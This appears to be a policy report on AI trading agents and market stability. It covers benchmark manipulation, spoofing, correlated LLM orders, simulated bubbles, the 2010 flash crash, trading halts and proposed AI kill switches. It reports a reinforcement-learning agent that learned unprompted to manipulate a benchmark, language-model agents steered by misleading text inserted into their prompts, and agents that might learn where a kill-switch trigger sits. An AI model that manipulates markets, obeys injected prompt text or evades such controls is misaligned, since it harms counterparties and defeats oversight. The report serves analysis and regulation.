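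Manipulation can be profitable even if the manipulative trades lose money. Zhang (2019) explains that contracts tied to a benchmark often have a much larger volume than the trades used to calculate it. A trader with many of these contracts can therefore gain by moving the relatively small market that sets the benchmark.

Suppose a trader has contracts that pay $2,000 for every cent by which a benchmark rises. Pushing the benchmark up by m cents costs the trader $100 × m² in bad trades, because each further cent costs more than the last. The most profitable move is 10 cents, which brings in $20,000 and costs $10,000, for a profit of $10,000. Anyone looking only at the trader's orders would see a $10,000 loss and think the agent trades badly.

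Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, tested whether a stronger agent can exploit weaker ones in a simulated market. One agent, the manipulator, held contracts tied to a benchmark calculated from the market's trades. Many background traders had no stake in the benchmark and used very simple strategies. The manipulator used either a simple strategy too or one learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table.

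The manipulator made less from its trades than before, but its gain on the contracts more than made up for this. The traders as a group also gained less from trading, though their total gains rose when the researchers included the manipulator's contracts. That could make manipulation look beneficial, but the total excluded the people on the other side of those contracts, who lost under natural assumptions.

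The learning agent manipulated the benchmark without being told to, because its reward included the value of its contracts and moving the benchmark increased that reward. A firm could create the same incentive by accident if it trained one agent on the combined profit of its trading desk and its contracts. Rewarding the agent only for its trades would remove the incentive, though the firm would also have to keep the agent from seeing the contracts' value in any other form.

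### Misleading orders

Spoofing works on agents that learn from the order book. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman simulated a market in which some traders used the book to predict which prices would be accepted and others ignored it. Those that used the book generally traded better, but only they could be misled by a spoofer, which could then move the price in its chosen direction.

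A more skilful agent can therefore be easier to exploit than a simple one. When Wang and Wellman let traders choose their strategies again in a market with a spoofer, fewer used the order book. In most markets, some traders still used it because its information was useful despite the spoofing, so the spoofer could still mislead them.

Traders could protect themselves by giving less weight to the kinds of orders that are usually cancelled before they execute. But honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices change, so traders would discount useful information too. The spoofing detectors that Kurshan and colleagues discuss have the same difficulty telling spoofing from honest market making, and a court may also have to decide whether anybody intended to mislead.

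### Remedies for each advantage

Each remedy deals with a particular source of advantage, and some are much closer to use than others.

| Source of advantage | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Limits on how much one trader can hold | In use for some derivatives |
| A benchmark that is cheap to move | Benchmarks based on more trades | In use |
| Speed and data | Access on equal terms | Partly in use |
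| Skill at predicting or steering rivals | Learning rules that resist exploitation | Theory only |

A position limit caps how many contracts one trader can hold. US and EU rules already impose such limits on some commodity derivatives. In the benchmark example, cutting the trader's contracts by nine-tenths lowers its gain to $200 for each cent it moves the price. Its most profitable move is then 1 cent, which brings in $200 and costs $100. A limit ten times as strict therefore reduces the distortion by a factor of 10 and the profit by a factor of 100, to $100, and few firms would risk an investigation for that amount.

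Position limits normally apply to each owner, which creates a loophole if agents coordinate without an agreement. Ten firms that each hold a tenth of the original contracts have the same combined interest in moving the benchmark as one owner holding them all. If their agents learned to act together, as the speculators did in the bubble simulations, they could move the benchmark while every firm stayed within its limit. Supervisors could add up the positions of agents that behave alike, but innocent firms that happen to use the same strategy would then have to share a limit.

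A limit on size can also make prices worse. In the two-trader market, a cap of 4 units per agent would stop the leader from buying 6 and restore equal profits of 16. But the final price would again be 4 below the asset's worth instead of 3, and the sellers would lose 5 more. A regulator would have to choose between protecting the follower and protecting the sellers.

Changing the benchmark protects everyone whose contracts depend on it. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) analyses how to calculate a benchmark from trades by people who profit from its level. If the administrator can't stop traders from splitting their orders, the best simple method is to weight each trade by its size. With nine honest trades of 1,000 shares at $100 and one manipulative trade of 1,000 shares at $101, the average is $100.10. If every trade counted equally, the manipulator could split its order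 into 100 parts and raise the average to about $100.92. Weighting by size keeps the average at $100.10 however the manipulator splits the order.

Volume-weighted averages are already common, and authorities have replaced Libor with rates based mainly on transactions. This makes manipulation more expensive but not impossible, since Shearer and Rauterberg's agent moved a benchmark that was also based on transactions. Using trades from a longer period would raise the cost further, but it would make the benchmark a less accurate measure of the price at any one moment, which matters to funds that have to trade at the published figure.

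Equal access to data and speed is partly in place. EU rules require exchanges to offer space for traders' computers beside their own on fair and non-discriminatory terms. But a small fund may be unable to afford the service even at the same price. Batch auctions would go further by making tiny speed advantages almost worthless.

Neither measure would do much about prediction. The leader and the follower in the two-trader market know the same asset value, see the same prices and trade at the same speed, but one earns twice as much as the other. The model in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* already executes trades in batches, and its learning agents still amplify trends. The study also shows that supervisors need statistics that account for the order of price changes, such as a test that compares the variance of price changes over short and long periods.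 If successive price moves are unrelated, the variance over ten minutes is about twice the variance over five. A higher ratio suggests that moves are reinforcing one another. The test could help a supervisor find amplified trends, but it would not show who caused them.

Learning rules that resist exploitation are still only a theoretical form of regulation. Researchers have known since 2005 how to convert a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so the mathematics isn't the main obstacle. A firm also has a reason to adopt such a rule on its own, because the rule protects its own agent, whereas a penalty for disrupting the market costs the first firm that adopts it.

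Making the rule compulsory would be hard to justify on present evidence. The rule might work too slowly to protect anyone in a market that changes every hour, and the theorems do not cover most of the private information and sequences of orders in real trading. It would also leave every learner open to exploitation by a leader that refuses to adapt. A firm in the follower's position might do better with a fixed order of 4, which would earn it 8 instead of 9 while the leader held out and 16 if the leader gave in.

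## Do trading agents amplify market shocks?

Trading agents amplify a shock when their trades move prices more than the news justifies. This could happen because the agents are too alike, so they read the same news the same way and all sell at once. It could also happen because agents with different goals react to one another, with one agent's trades prompting another's. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. A greater variety of agents should help if the problem is similarity, but could make things worse if the problem is how different agents interact.

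### Small similarities add up

In the earlier example of 20 agents that each sell 5,000 shares, the agents behave identically. Much weaker similarity is enough to cause trouble. Suppose 100 agents are each as likely to buy as to sell, and their orders have a typical size of 1 (measured by the standard deviation). If the agents act independently, most of the buying and selling cancels out. If each pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of total order flow is

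√(N + N(N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents. The first N comes from each agent's own variation, and the second term comes from the pairs. With no correlation, the result is √100, or 10. With a correlation of 0.1, it is √(100 + 9,900 × 0.1), or about 33.

A correlation of 0.1 between two trading agents' orders is hard to notice, because one agent's orders explain only 1% of the variation in the other's. But across many agents, it can make large sell-offs much more common. Suppose 100 agents trade in a market that can absorb net sales of 30 units per period, and each agent's net orders follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. If total order flow also follows a bell curve, independent agents would exceed the limit about once in 740 periods, while agents with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 would exceed it almost one period in five.

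Adding agents doesn't remove the risk from correlated orders. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation of their total order is 100 if they are independent and about 3,160 if they are correlated. Per agent, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01 if they are independent but hardly changes if they are correlated. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a risk floor, because the variance of the agents' average order stays above ρ times the variance of a single agent's order however many agents join.

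The formula measures only the size of the swings, and a large swing can be useful. If a share is clearly too cheap, 100 agents buying it together will correct the price faster. Ross and colleagues therefore split each order into a part that responds to the gap between price and value, and a remainder; the danger comes from correlation in the remainder.

### The argument about shared models and data

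*Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), by Lily Bailey and Gary Gensler, then at MIT and later chair of the SEC, is the best-known early version of the similarity argument. They argued that wide use of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) could make the financial system more fragile, because firms would rely on the same large datasets and choose similar model designs, making their predictions more alike. They also argued that existing rules, which dated from an earlier generation of analytical methods, would probably not deal with this.

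Gensler and Bailey reasoned from incentives and had no language-model traders to measure. Ross and colleagues have since tested the idea by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained, then compared what was left. The floor was about half the variance of a single model, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5. If 100 trading agents were this correlated, the standard deviation in the example above would be about 70.

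*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from prediction markets, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, this implies a correlation of nearly 0.7.

The more capable models in Ross and colleagues' test gave more similar answers, and coming from the same company made no clear difference to how similar two models were. Spreading business among suppliers may therefore not create much variety. But seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the statistical tests suggest. Weaker models may also give noisier answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model. Some of the remaining similarity was probably sensible, since a good trader might also respond to a trend or an analyst's view.

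### Copying others and thinking alike

Language models seem less inclined than people to copy other traders. Economists study copying with an experiment in which each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint, right 70% of the time, about whether an asset is good. Suppose the first two traders buy and the third gets a hint to sell. If the first two followed their hints, the asset is still 70% likely to be good, so if the price hasn't changed, the third trader does best to ignore the hint and buy. Everyone after that faces the same choice and buys too. This is called an information cascade, and it can start from two wrong hints.

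*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives figures for an experiment of this kind, first run on finance professionals. The models followed their private hint 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

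This independence weakened when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, as a trading firm presumably would. The models began to join profitable cascades, though they still passed up most of them, and they also joined more cascades that lost money than before. Other research found that models copy analysts' ratings when the ratings appear in the prompt.

These results are consistent with the high correlations above. The experiment gives each trader a separate hint, while real agents may all read the same announcement. If 100 copies of a model read it and each decides to sell, the market receives 100 sell orders even though no copy imitated another. A low tendency to copy therefore reduces one source of herding, but not the one that worried Gensler and Bailey.

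### When the shared information is wrong

The information given to similar agents strongly affects whether they calm or disturb a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset, whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The language-model agents in each market were copies of one model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Any other traders acted at random. When the agents received a reasonably accurate estimate of the asset's value, prices followed that value more closely as language models replaced random traders. With only language models trading, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

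The researchers then added eight misleading comments to every agent's prompt in every round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. Prices became less accurate as the number of language models increased, until the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the asset's value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so with the misleading comments.

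Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, yet more than half of its orders pushed the price the wrong way. The test was harsh because real news reports rarely agree so completely or include trading instructions. It partly tested whether models obey text inserted into their prompts. Still, a false story that spreads quickly online could briefly create similar conditions, and anyone who planted it could trade against the agents that acted on it.

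### Bubbles in simulated markets

Bubbles are another test of stability, since prices can move far from an asset's value without any news. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put eight GPT-4o agents in a market with an order book and an asset worth $28. Two were optimists, two speculators and two market makers, and two had no special role. The price climbed towards $28 within 15 rounds when it started at $14, but stayed far above $28 when it started at $56.

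The agents may be worse at correcting high prices, but the experiment's design probably contributed. Two of the eight were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and agents could not sell shares they did not own. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models could destabilise a market by responding alike. The experiment can't test this because every agent used the same model.

Lopez-Lira also found that the agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that agents expected recent price moves to continue, and that changing the prompt changed habits like this. Two firms using different models could therefore trade alike if they wrote similar prompts.

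Henning and colleagues compared six models trading an asset that was worth 14 throughout. In each of 30 periods, all agents placed their orders at the same time. The researchers ran three markets for each model, with 20 copies of it in each market, and three mixed markets with four copies of each model. They compared these with 19 markets of people.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
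|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| All six models together | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Every group of models did much better than people. Mixed groups had middling results, worse than those of the best models alone. Two of the three mixed markets stayed near 14, but the third had a noticeable bubble. Three runs are too few to estimate how often mixed markets would have bubbles, and all six models are now old.

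Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran far more mixed markets, using newer models. In their experiment, six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60 and earn more for accurate forecasts. They do not place orders. A formula sets the price from the average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, and if everyone forecasts 100, it is 98.1. A forecasting error that everyone shares therefore moves the price almost to the forecast.

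The researchers tested 15 models, each trading only with copies of itself. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. Four models produced a bubble in every run, one did in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. Human traders produced bubbles in five of six markets in the original experiment. The models that produced bubbles were mostly of middling ability, good enough to project a trend but less likely to work out the asset's value.

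Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two had produced bubbles by themselves, and two others had stayed at or very near 60. Bubbles still formed in about half of the 50 runs. In 12% of runs, the bubble followed a fairly calm first half, so a calm start was not a reliable sign of stability.

The stable models became unstable because accurate forecasts of the asset's value no longer earned a reward. Suppose two agents forecast 200 and four forecast 60. The average forecast is about 107, and the formula gives a price of about 104. The four sensible agents are wrong by 44 and earn nothing, because the reward is zero for errors above 7. This gives them good reason to start following the trend, which pushes the price even higher.

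GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash adapted quite differently when the researchers placed each with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that reliably produces bubbles. GPT-5 Mini followed the trend cautiously, and bubbles took longer to form than with six copies of Qwen3-14B (9.2 periods instead of 6.6). Gemini 3 Flash predicted what the others would forecast. It earned 38% more than they did, and bubbles formed and burst slightly faster. Part of its advantage may have come from memory, because it recognised the published experiment and sometimes referred to a price formula that was not in its prompt.

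### Agents with different goals

A stable trader and an unstable one can produce a price cycle that neither would produce alone. Suppose a false rumour has just lifted a price to 10 above the asset's value. A value trader's orders move the price back by half the gap each period. A trend-follower's orders repeat the last price change.

| Periods after the rumour | Gap with value trader only | Gap with trend-follower only | Gap with both |
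|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 40 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 60 | −14.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 110 | 15.0 |

With both in the market, the price swings indefinitely between about 15 above the asset's value and 15 below it. The swings die out if the trend-follower repeats only 80% of the last price change, and they grow if it repeats more than 100%.

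The two agents are very different. The correlation between their orders over a full cycle is about −0.35, so a supervisor that looked only for similar trades would see nothing wrong. Replacing one of them with a third kind of agent might calm the market or disturb it further, depending on how strongly the new agent reacted.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a more complicated version in which AI agents trade electricity. Some agents follow trends, while others sell in bubbles and buy in crashes. A third group makes small purchases to fake the start of a trend, waits for the trend-followers to buy, and sells to them at the higher price. Darius and colleagues expect bubbles of many sizes to form and burst, in a pattern too sensitive to small events for anyone to predict.

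The researchers built this scenario from earlier literature. They did not simulate the market or estimate how strong each group would have to be, and the two-agent example shows that this strength matters a great deal. They also say that the agents that trade against trends help to stabilise prices. The fake trend is the most plausible part of the scenario, because the planning agents described in the previous section learned to profit from trend-followers in much the same way.

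Some researchers think a few adaptive agents would be enough to change a market's behaviour. In a session transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which trading became synchronised, with a series of crises, once AI made up about 6% of the market. Kedrosky called the work "purely experimental", and the figure probably depends on how strongly the simulated agents respond to one another. In another of his simulations, language models faced disguised versions of seven historical crises. They tended to react little to the serious ones and overreact to trivial events. Agents like that might slow a panic at first, but they could also all be holding the same losing assets when they did react.

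### The Bank of England's assessments

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), firms might take similar positions because they use the same few models or datasets, or because they settle on similar designs. In a crisis, those trading with borrowed money would then have to sell at the same time. The Bank listed a separate risk that an agent would exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies and learn that crises were profitable, like Hall's imagined agent Flo.

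It also gave reasons why AI might make markets safer. Better risk management could leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden fall, and investment products designed for individual clients could make portfolios less alike.

By November 2026 the Bank of England was more worried about AI in general, saying that common technologies and suppliers were tying the financial system more closely together. The same report describes how hedge funds used borrowed money to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds, and how their selling contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited. The Bank does not attribute this episode to AI agents, so it is evidence only for the danger of similar strategies.

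Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered agents to have limited use in the most important financial functions. In the October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Even with human control, trades may be less varied than this suggests. If 50 fund managers ask the same model whether to sell and most take its advice, their trades will be correlated even though a person approved each one.

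The Bank hopes to learn more from Project Logos, its joint experiment with the Bundesbank and the BIS. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, they will also study how the agents amplify stress and test interventions.

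The BIS had published no results when it last updated the project's page in June 2026, and the work was still under way in November. The project's design suits slow decisions about what to hold, such as a pension fund's move from shares to bonds. It will probably reveal less about fast trading in an order book, where a chain reaction can finish before a language model replies.

### Would requiring different models help?

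If similarity is the problem, a regulator could require a variety of models or limit how many firms rely on one supplier. In Ross and colleagues' framework, the remainder of each order consists of a part shared by agents with the same model, a part shared by every agent in the market, and a part unique to the agent. Using different models reduces only the first part, which limits how much either rule could achieve.

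Suppose these parts account for 20%, 10% and 70% of an order's variance. Two agents with the same model then have a correlation of 0.3, and two with different models have a correlation of 0.1. Now suppose a misleading story reaches everyone and raises the variance of the market-wide part from 0.1 to 1.1. For 100 agents, the standard deviation of total order flow would be:

| Models in the market | Normal conditions | After the misleading story |
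|---|---|---|
| One | 55 | 114 |
| Five, with 20 agents each | 38 | 107 |
| 100 | 33 | 105 |

Five different models are enough to get most of the benefit of variety in normal conditions, so a modest rule requiring variety might be worth having. But variety barely helps when all the agents have read the same false story, which is when it would matter most. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* similarly argues, on different grounds, that agents need independent surroundings more than different underlying models.

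The example also assumes that different models behave differently. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies were more alike than weak models from the same company, so a rule based on the number of suppliers could miss most of the similarity. Hall argued that nobody will pay for a worse design, so firms are also unlikely to create variety voluntarily.

Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that requiring a variety of models could make a market more or less stable, depending on which models firms would otherwise have chosen. Their mixed market was more stable than one made up entirely of Qwen3-14B, which always had a bubble, but less stable than one made up entirely of GPT-5 Mini, which never did.

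The case for limiting reliance on one supplier is stronger as protection against outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers worldwide, including some banking and payment services. Suppose the market makers behind 60% of all standing offers used one company's model, and it failed. With 40% of the offers left, a given sale would move the price about 2.5 times as far as before. With a cap of 20% of the market per supplier, the failure of one supplier's model would make the same sale move the price only 1.25 times as far. The cap would help even if all the models behaved alike, but it would not protect against an outage at a cloud company that all the suppliers rent computers from.

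A more direct approach is to regulate similar behaviour. A supervisor could send the same invented news stories to agents at many firms and measure how closely their orders matched. Firms whose agents' orders were highly correlated with those of the rest of the market could then face tighter limits on borrowing. The test would detect similar behaviour caused by similar prompts as well as by similar models. Firms might add random variation during the test to pass it, so the supervisor would have to compare the results with the agents' real trades.

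### Telling the two explanations apart

An experiment could separate the explanations by controlling what the agents see. In one version, agents would trade in a simulated market where each agent's orders change the prices the others act on. In the other, they would receive the same news but see recorded prices that their orders could not affect. Researchers could run both versions first with agents that all use one model, then with agents that use several.

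| Change to the experiment | If agents are too alike | If agents set one another off |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prices replace live ones | Agents still sell together | Most of the selling disappears |
| Several models replace one | Swings shrink | Swings may shrink, stay the same or grow |
| Each agent reads different news | Swings shrink | Swings continue once prices start to move |

Nigmatulin and colleagues used a similar method when they hid orders from their simulated traders. None of the bubble experiments included a version with recorded prices, so they can't show how much each source contributed to the instability.

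In real markets, a supervisor could start with an established measure of herding, named after the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. It takes the difference between the share of traders buying an asset and the usual share, then subtracts the difference expected from chance alone. If 50 of 100 agents normally buy and 80 buy today, the difference is 30 percentage points. Chance would account for about 4 of those points, so the herding measure is about 26. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied such measures to live trading by AI agents.

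That measure can't by itself show whether agents are all selling for the same reason or because each saw the price fall. Timing would help, because agents that react alike to an announcement should trade at about the same moment, before the price has moved far, whereas a chain reaction spreads step by step as the price changes. Model updates would help too. If a supplier changes its model on a quiet day and all its customers' orders shift together, the shared model is the likely cause. To detect such a shift, a supervisor would need the order labels suggested earlier, with the model and prompt added.

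## Can trading halts and kill switches contain a failure?

During a crash, supervisors may not know whether agents are selling for the same reason or triggering one another's sales. A trading halt temporarily stops the selling in either case. Exchanges have used automatic halts for decades, so there is evidence from real markets. The most studied case is the US flash crash of 6 May 2010. The futures market paused for five seconds and then recovered, while many individual shares fell further as trading firms shut off their own programs at different times.

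### From 2:32 to 3:00 on 6 May 2010

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, investigated the crash for almost five months. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report. Share prices had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek debt, and the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fewer buyers than usual.

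At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, regardless of price. It finished in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

Fast trading firms bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market. Both markets dropped about 3% in those four minutes.

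By 2:45:13 the fast firms were largely trading with one another. Over the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in about the same time.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders executed (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

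Individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms' trading programs had switched themselves off when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to turn them back on. These firms told the SEC's investigators that they were hitting their risk limits and could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault (Berman 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). Procter & Gamble was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Berman points out that about $25 million of buying at the first price would have prevented the second fall, but nobody supplied it. The share rose by more than 25% in the following five minutes.

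Market makers had a duty to keep quoting, so some left placeholder quotes at absurd prices, such as one cent. With the real quotes gone, customers' orders executed against the placeholders. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:00 most share prices were back to normal.

### The dispute over what caused it

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low point. In that time, all investors with a lasting reason to sell sold over 80,000, while those with a lasting reason to buy bought about 50,000. The program's sales were larger than the gap of roughly 30,000, which is good evidence that they contributed to the fall, though some of the other sellers may have been reacting to the program.

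The volume target also made the program sell faster when other traders traded more. Suppose ordinary trading is 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program, which targets 9% of volume, begins by selling 900. If fast firms pass those contracts around until each one adds five contracts to the volume, the program sells 9% of 14,500, or 1,305, in the next minute, and its sales eventually settle at about 1,640 a minute. If each contract adds more than about 11, sales keep growing. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, says that the burst of trading between fast firms accelerated the sale and probably made it move the price further.

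Kyle, the economist Andrei Kirilenko and two others found that fast firms held far too few contracts to cause the crash or prevent it. The firms dampened the fall while they were buying and made it worse when they sold. They were also trading much as they had on the three previous days, so a monitor that looked for unusual behaviour would have missed them. Berman similarly rejects both the view that fast traders started the crash and the view that they stabilise prices. In the share market, 17 of these firms did 40% to 50% of all trading by value, and they took about as much liquidity as they provided.

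CME, which owns the futures exchange, took a more favourable view. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate two weeks after the crash that CME's markets had functioned properly. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the pause at least worked as intended.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-Mini. Shortly before the crash, he had placed about $200 million of sell orders that he planned to cancel. The CFTC said he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. But Sarao had been using similar methods since 2009 without causing a crash. His orders probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause.

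### The halts that followed

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they triggered only if the Dow Jones index fell at least 10%, and it fell about 9%. Berman compares firms pausing on their own to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people can't see. Regulators wanted everyone to stop together. They began with a trial that paused trading in a large company's stock after its price moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced this with price bands and lowered the thresholds for the market-wide circuit breakers.

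| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Down 13% | Another 15-minute stop |
| Down 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| A large company's share reaches 5% above or below its average price over the last five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds |
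| A smaller company's share reaches 10% above or below that average | Same |

The 7% and 13% stops do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The bands are wider for very cheap shares and, near the close, for large companies. Britain pauses trading in individual shares but has no market-wide breaker of this kind.

Bands are better than cancelling bad trades afterwards. In 2010 the exchanges cancelled every trade at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Suppose a trader bought a $40 share for $15 during the crash and then sold it for $38. Cancelling only the first trade leaves the trader owing a share that now costs $40, which turns a $23 profit into a $2 loss. Firms told investigators they had worried about this during the crash, which gave them another reason not to buy when buyers were most needed. With bands, the $15 trade cannot happen. Since 2022, exchanges have generally let trades inside the bands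 stand.

### Do halts calm markets?

The five-second pause in 2010 is weaker evidence for trading halts than its timing suggests. The price had already fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and buyers might have arrived without the pause. It was far too short for people to work out what was happening, so most of the benefit must have come from programs and from orders already on their way. CME's software made 77 such pauses in 2010, only eight of them in share-index contracts.

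Studies that cover more halts have found mixed results. In 1994 Charles Lee and two co-authors compared New York Stock Exchange halts with similar moments when trading had continued. Volatility over the next full trading day was 50% to 115% higher after the halts. The halted shares may have had bigger news, though the researchers tried to allow for that. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) found that the pauses introduced after the flash crash broke price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and spreads were higher afterwards.

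A known limit may also draw prices towards it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6%, trading will end for the day at 7%, and a fund needs cash today. If it cannot sell, it will have to borrow at a cost of 3% of its holding. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the market will close before it sells, waiting costs 1.2% on average, so it will sell now, even at a price 1% lower. If enough funds do the same, their sales will push the index down to the 7% limit and close the market.

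China seemed to provide a real case in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index's loss reached 5% in the early afternoon and 7% within several minutes of reopening. On 7 January, the loss reached 5% about 12 minutes after the opening and 7% within two minutes of the restart, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes that day. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

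The index rose about 2% the next day, but fell 5% the following Monday with no breaker in place. Other bad news that month, including a falling currency, also contributed, so the breaker did not cause the whole decline. The best sign of a magnet effect is how quickly the index fell again after each restart.

The two limits were also close together. The first two US limits are six percentage points apart, and the S&P 500 hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 without reaching the 13% limit on any of them. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where shares then had daily limits of 7%, found strong evidence that prices sped up towards the upper limit but only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one. So the magnet effect is probably real, but its size depends on the design of the limits.

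Halting shares one by one can also stop traders from keeping a fund's price in line with the shares it holds. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the US price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Normally, if the fund is cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the basket until the gap closes. They could not do this safely while some of the shares were paused or had not opened. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded 26% below its previous close, although the index was down only about 5% at its lowest. The index's fall was too small to trigger the market-wide breaker, which would at least have stopped the fund and its basket together.

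### Crypto in October 2025

Crypto exchanges have no common trading halt. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to about $105,000 within hours. Some smaller tokens lost more than half their value.

Borrowing made the fall much worse. When losses have used up nearly all of a borrower's own money, the exchange's software closes the position by selling the token, which lowers the price and adds to other borrowers' losses. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this way in about a day.

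Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about $0.65 on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Some exchanges could not collect enough from losing traders to cover the winners' gains, so they forcibly closed winning positions. A trader who had bought one token and bet against another as a hedge could lose the hedge while the first token was still falling.

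A market-wide halt would have given borrowers time to add money and let traders compare prices across exchanges. But crypto traders can borrow far more against their holdings than share investors usually can, so the lack of a halt explains only part of the difference. A halt on just one exchange could even have made things worse by sending its sellers to the others.

### A kill switch for AI agents

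In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of controls that would limit or stop trading across the whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She posed this as a question for the Bank of England's simulations and did not propose a design. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

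A firm's kill switch stops that firm's orders, and an ordinary circuit breaker stops everyone's. A switch for AI agents would stop some traders and let the rest continue, which is close to what went wrong in the 2010 flash crash.

A kill switch would also have to be used quickly. The E-Mini went from its first sharp fall to its low in less than five minutes, so officials who needed ten minutes to agree would have acted too late. Exchanges are best placed to act that fast, but each can stop trading only in its own market and loses business when it does. A public authority could halt trading on all UK exchanges, but not on the foreign ones where the same agents trade. An automatic trigger would be fast enough, but agents like Hall's Flo can learn where a fixed trigger is. A firm whose programs did not count as AI would have a particular reason to set it off, because its competitors would have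 to stop trading for a while.

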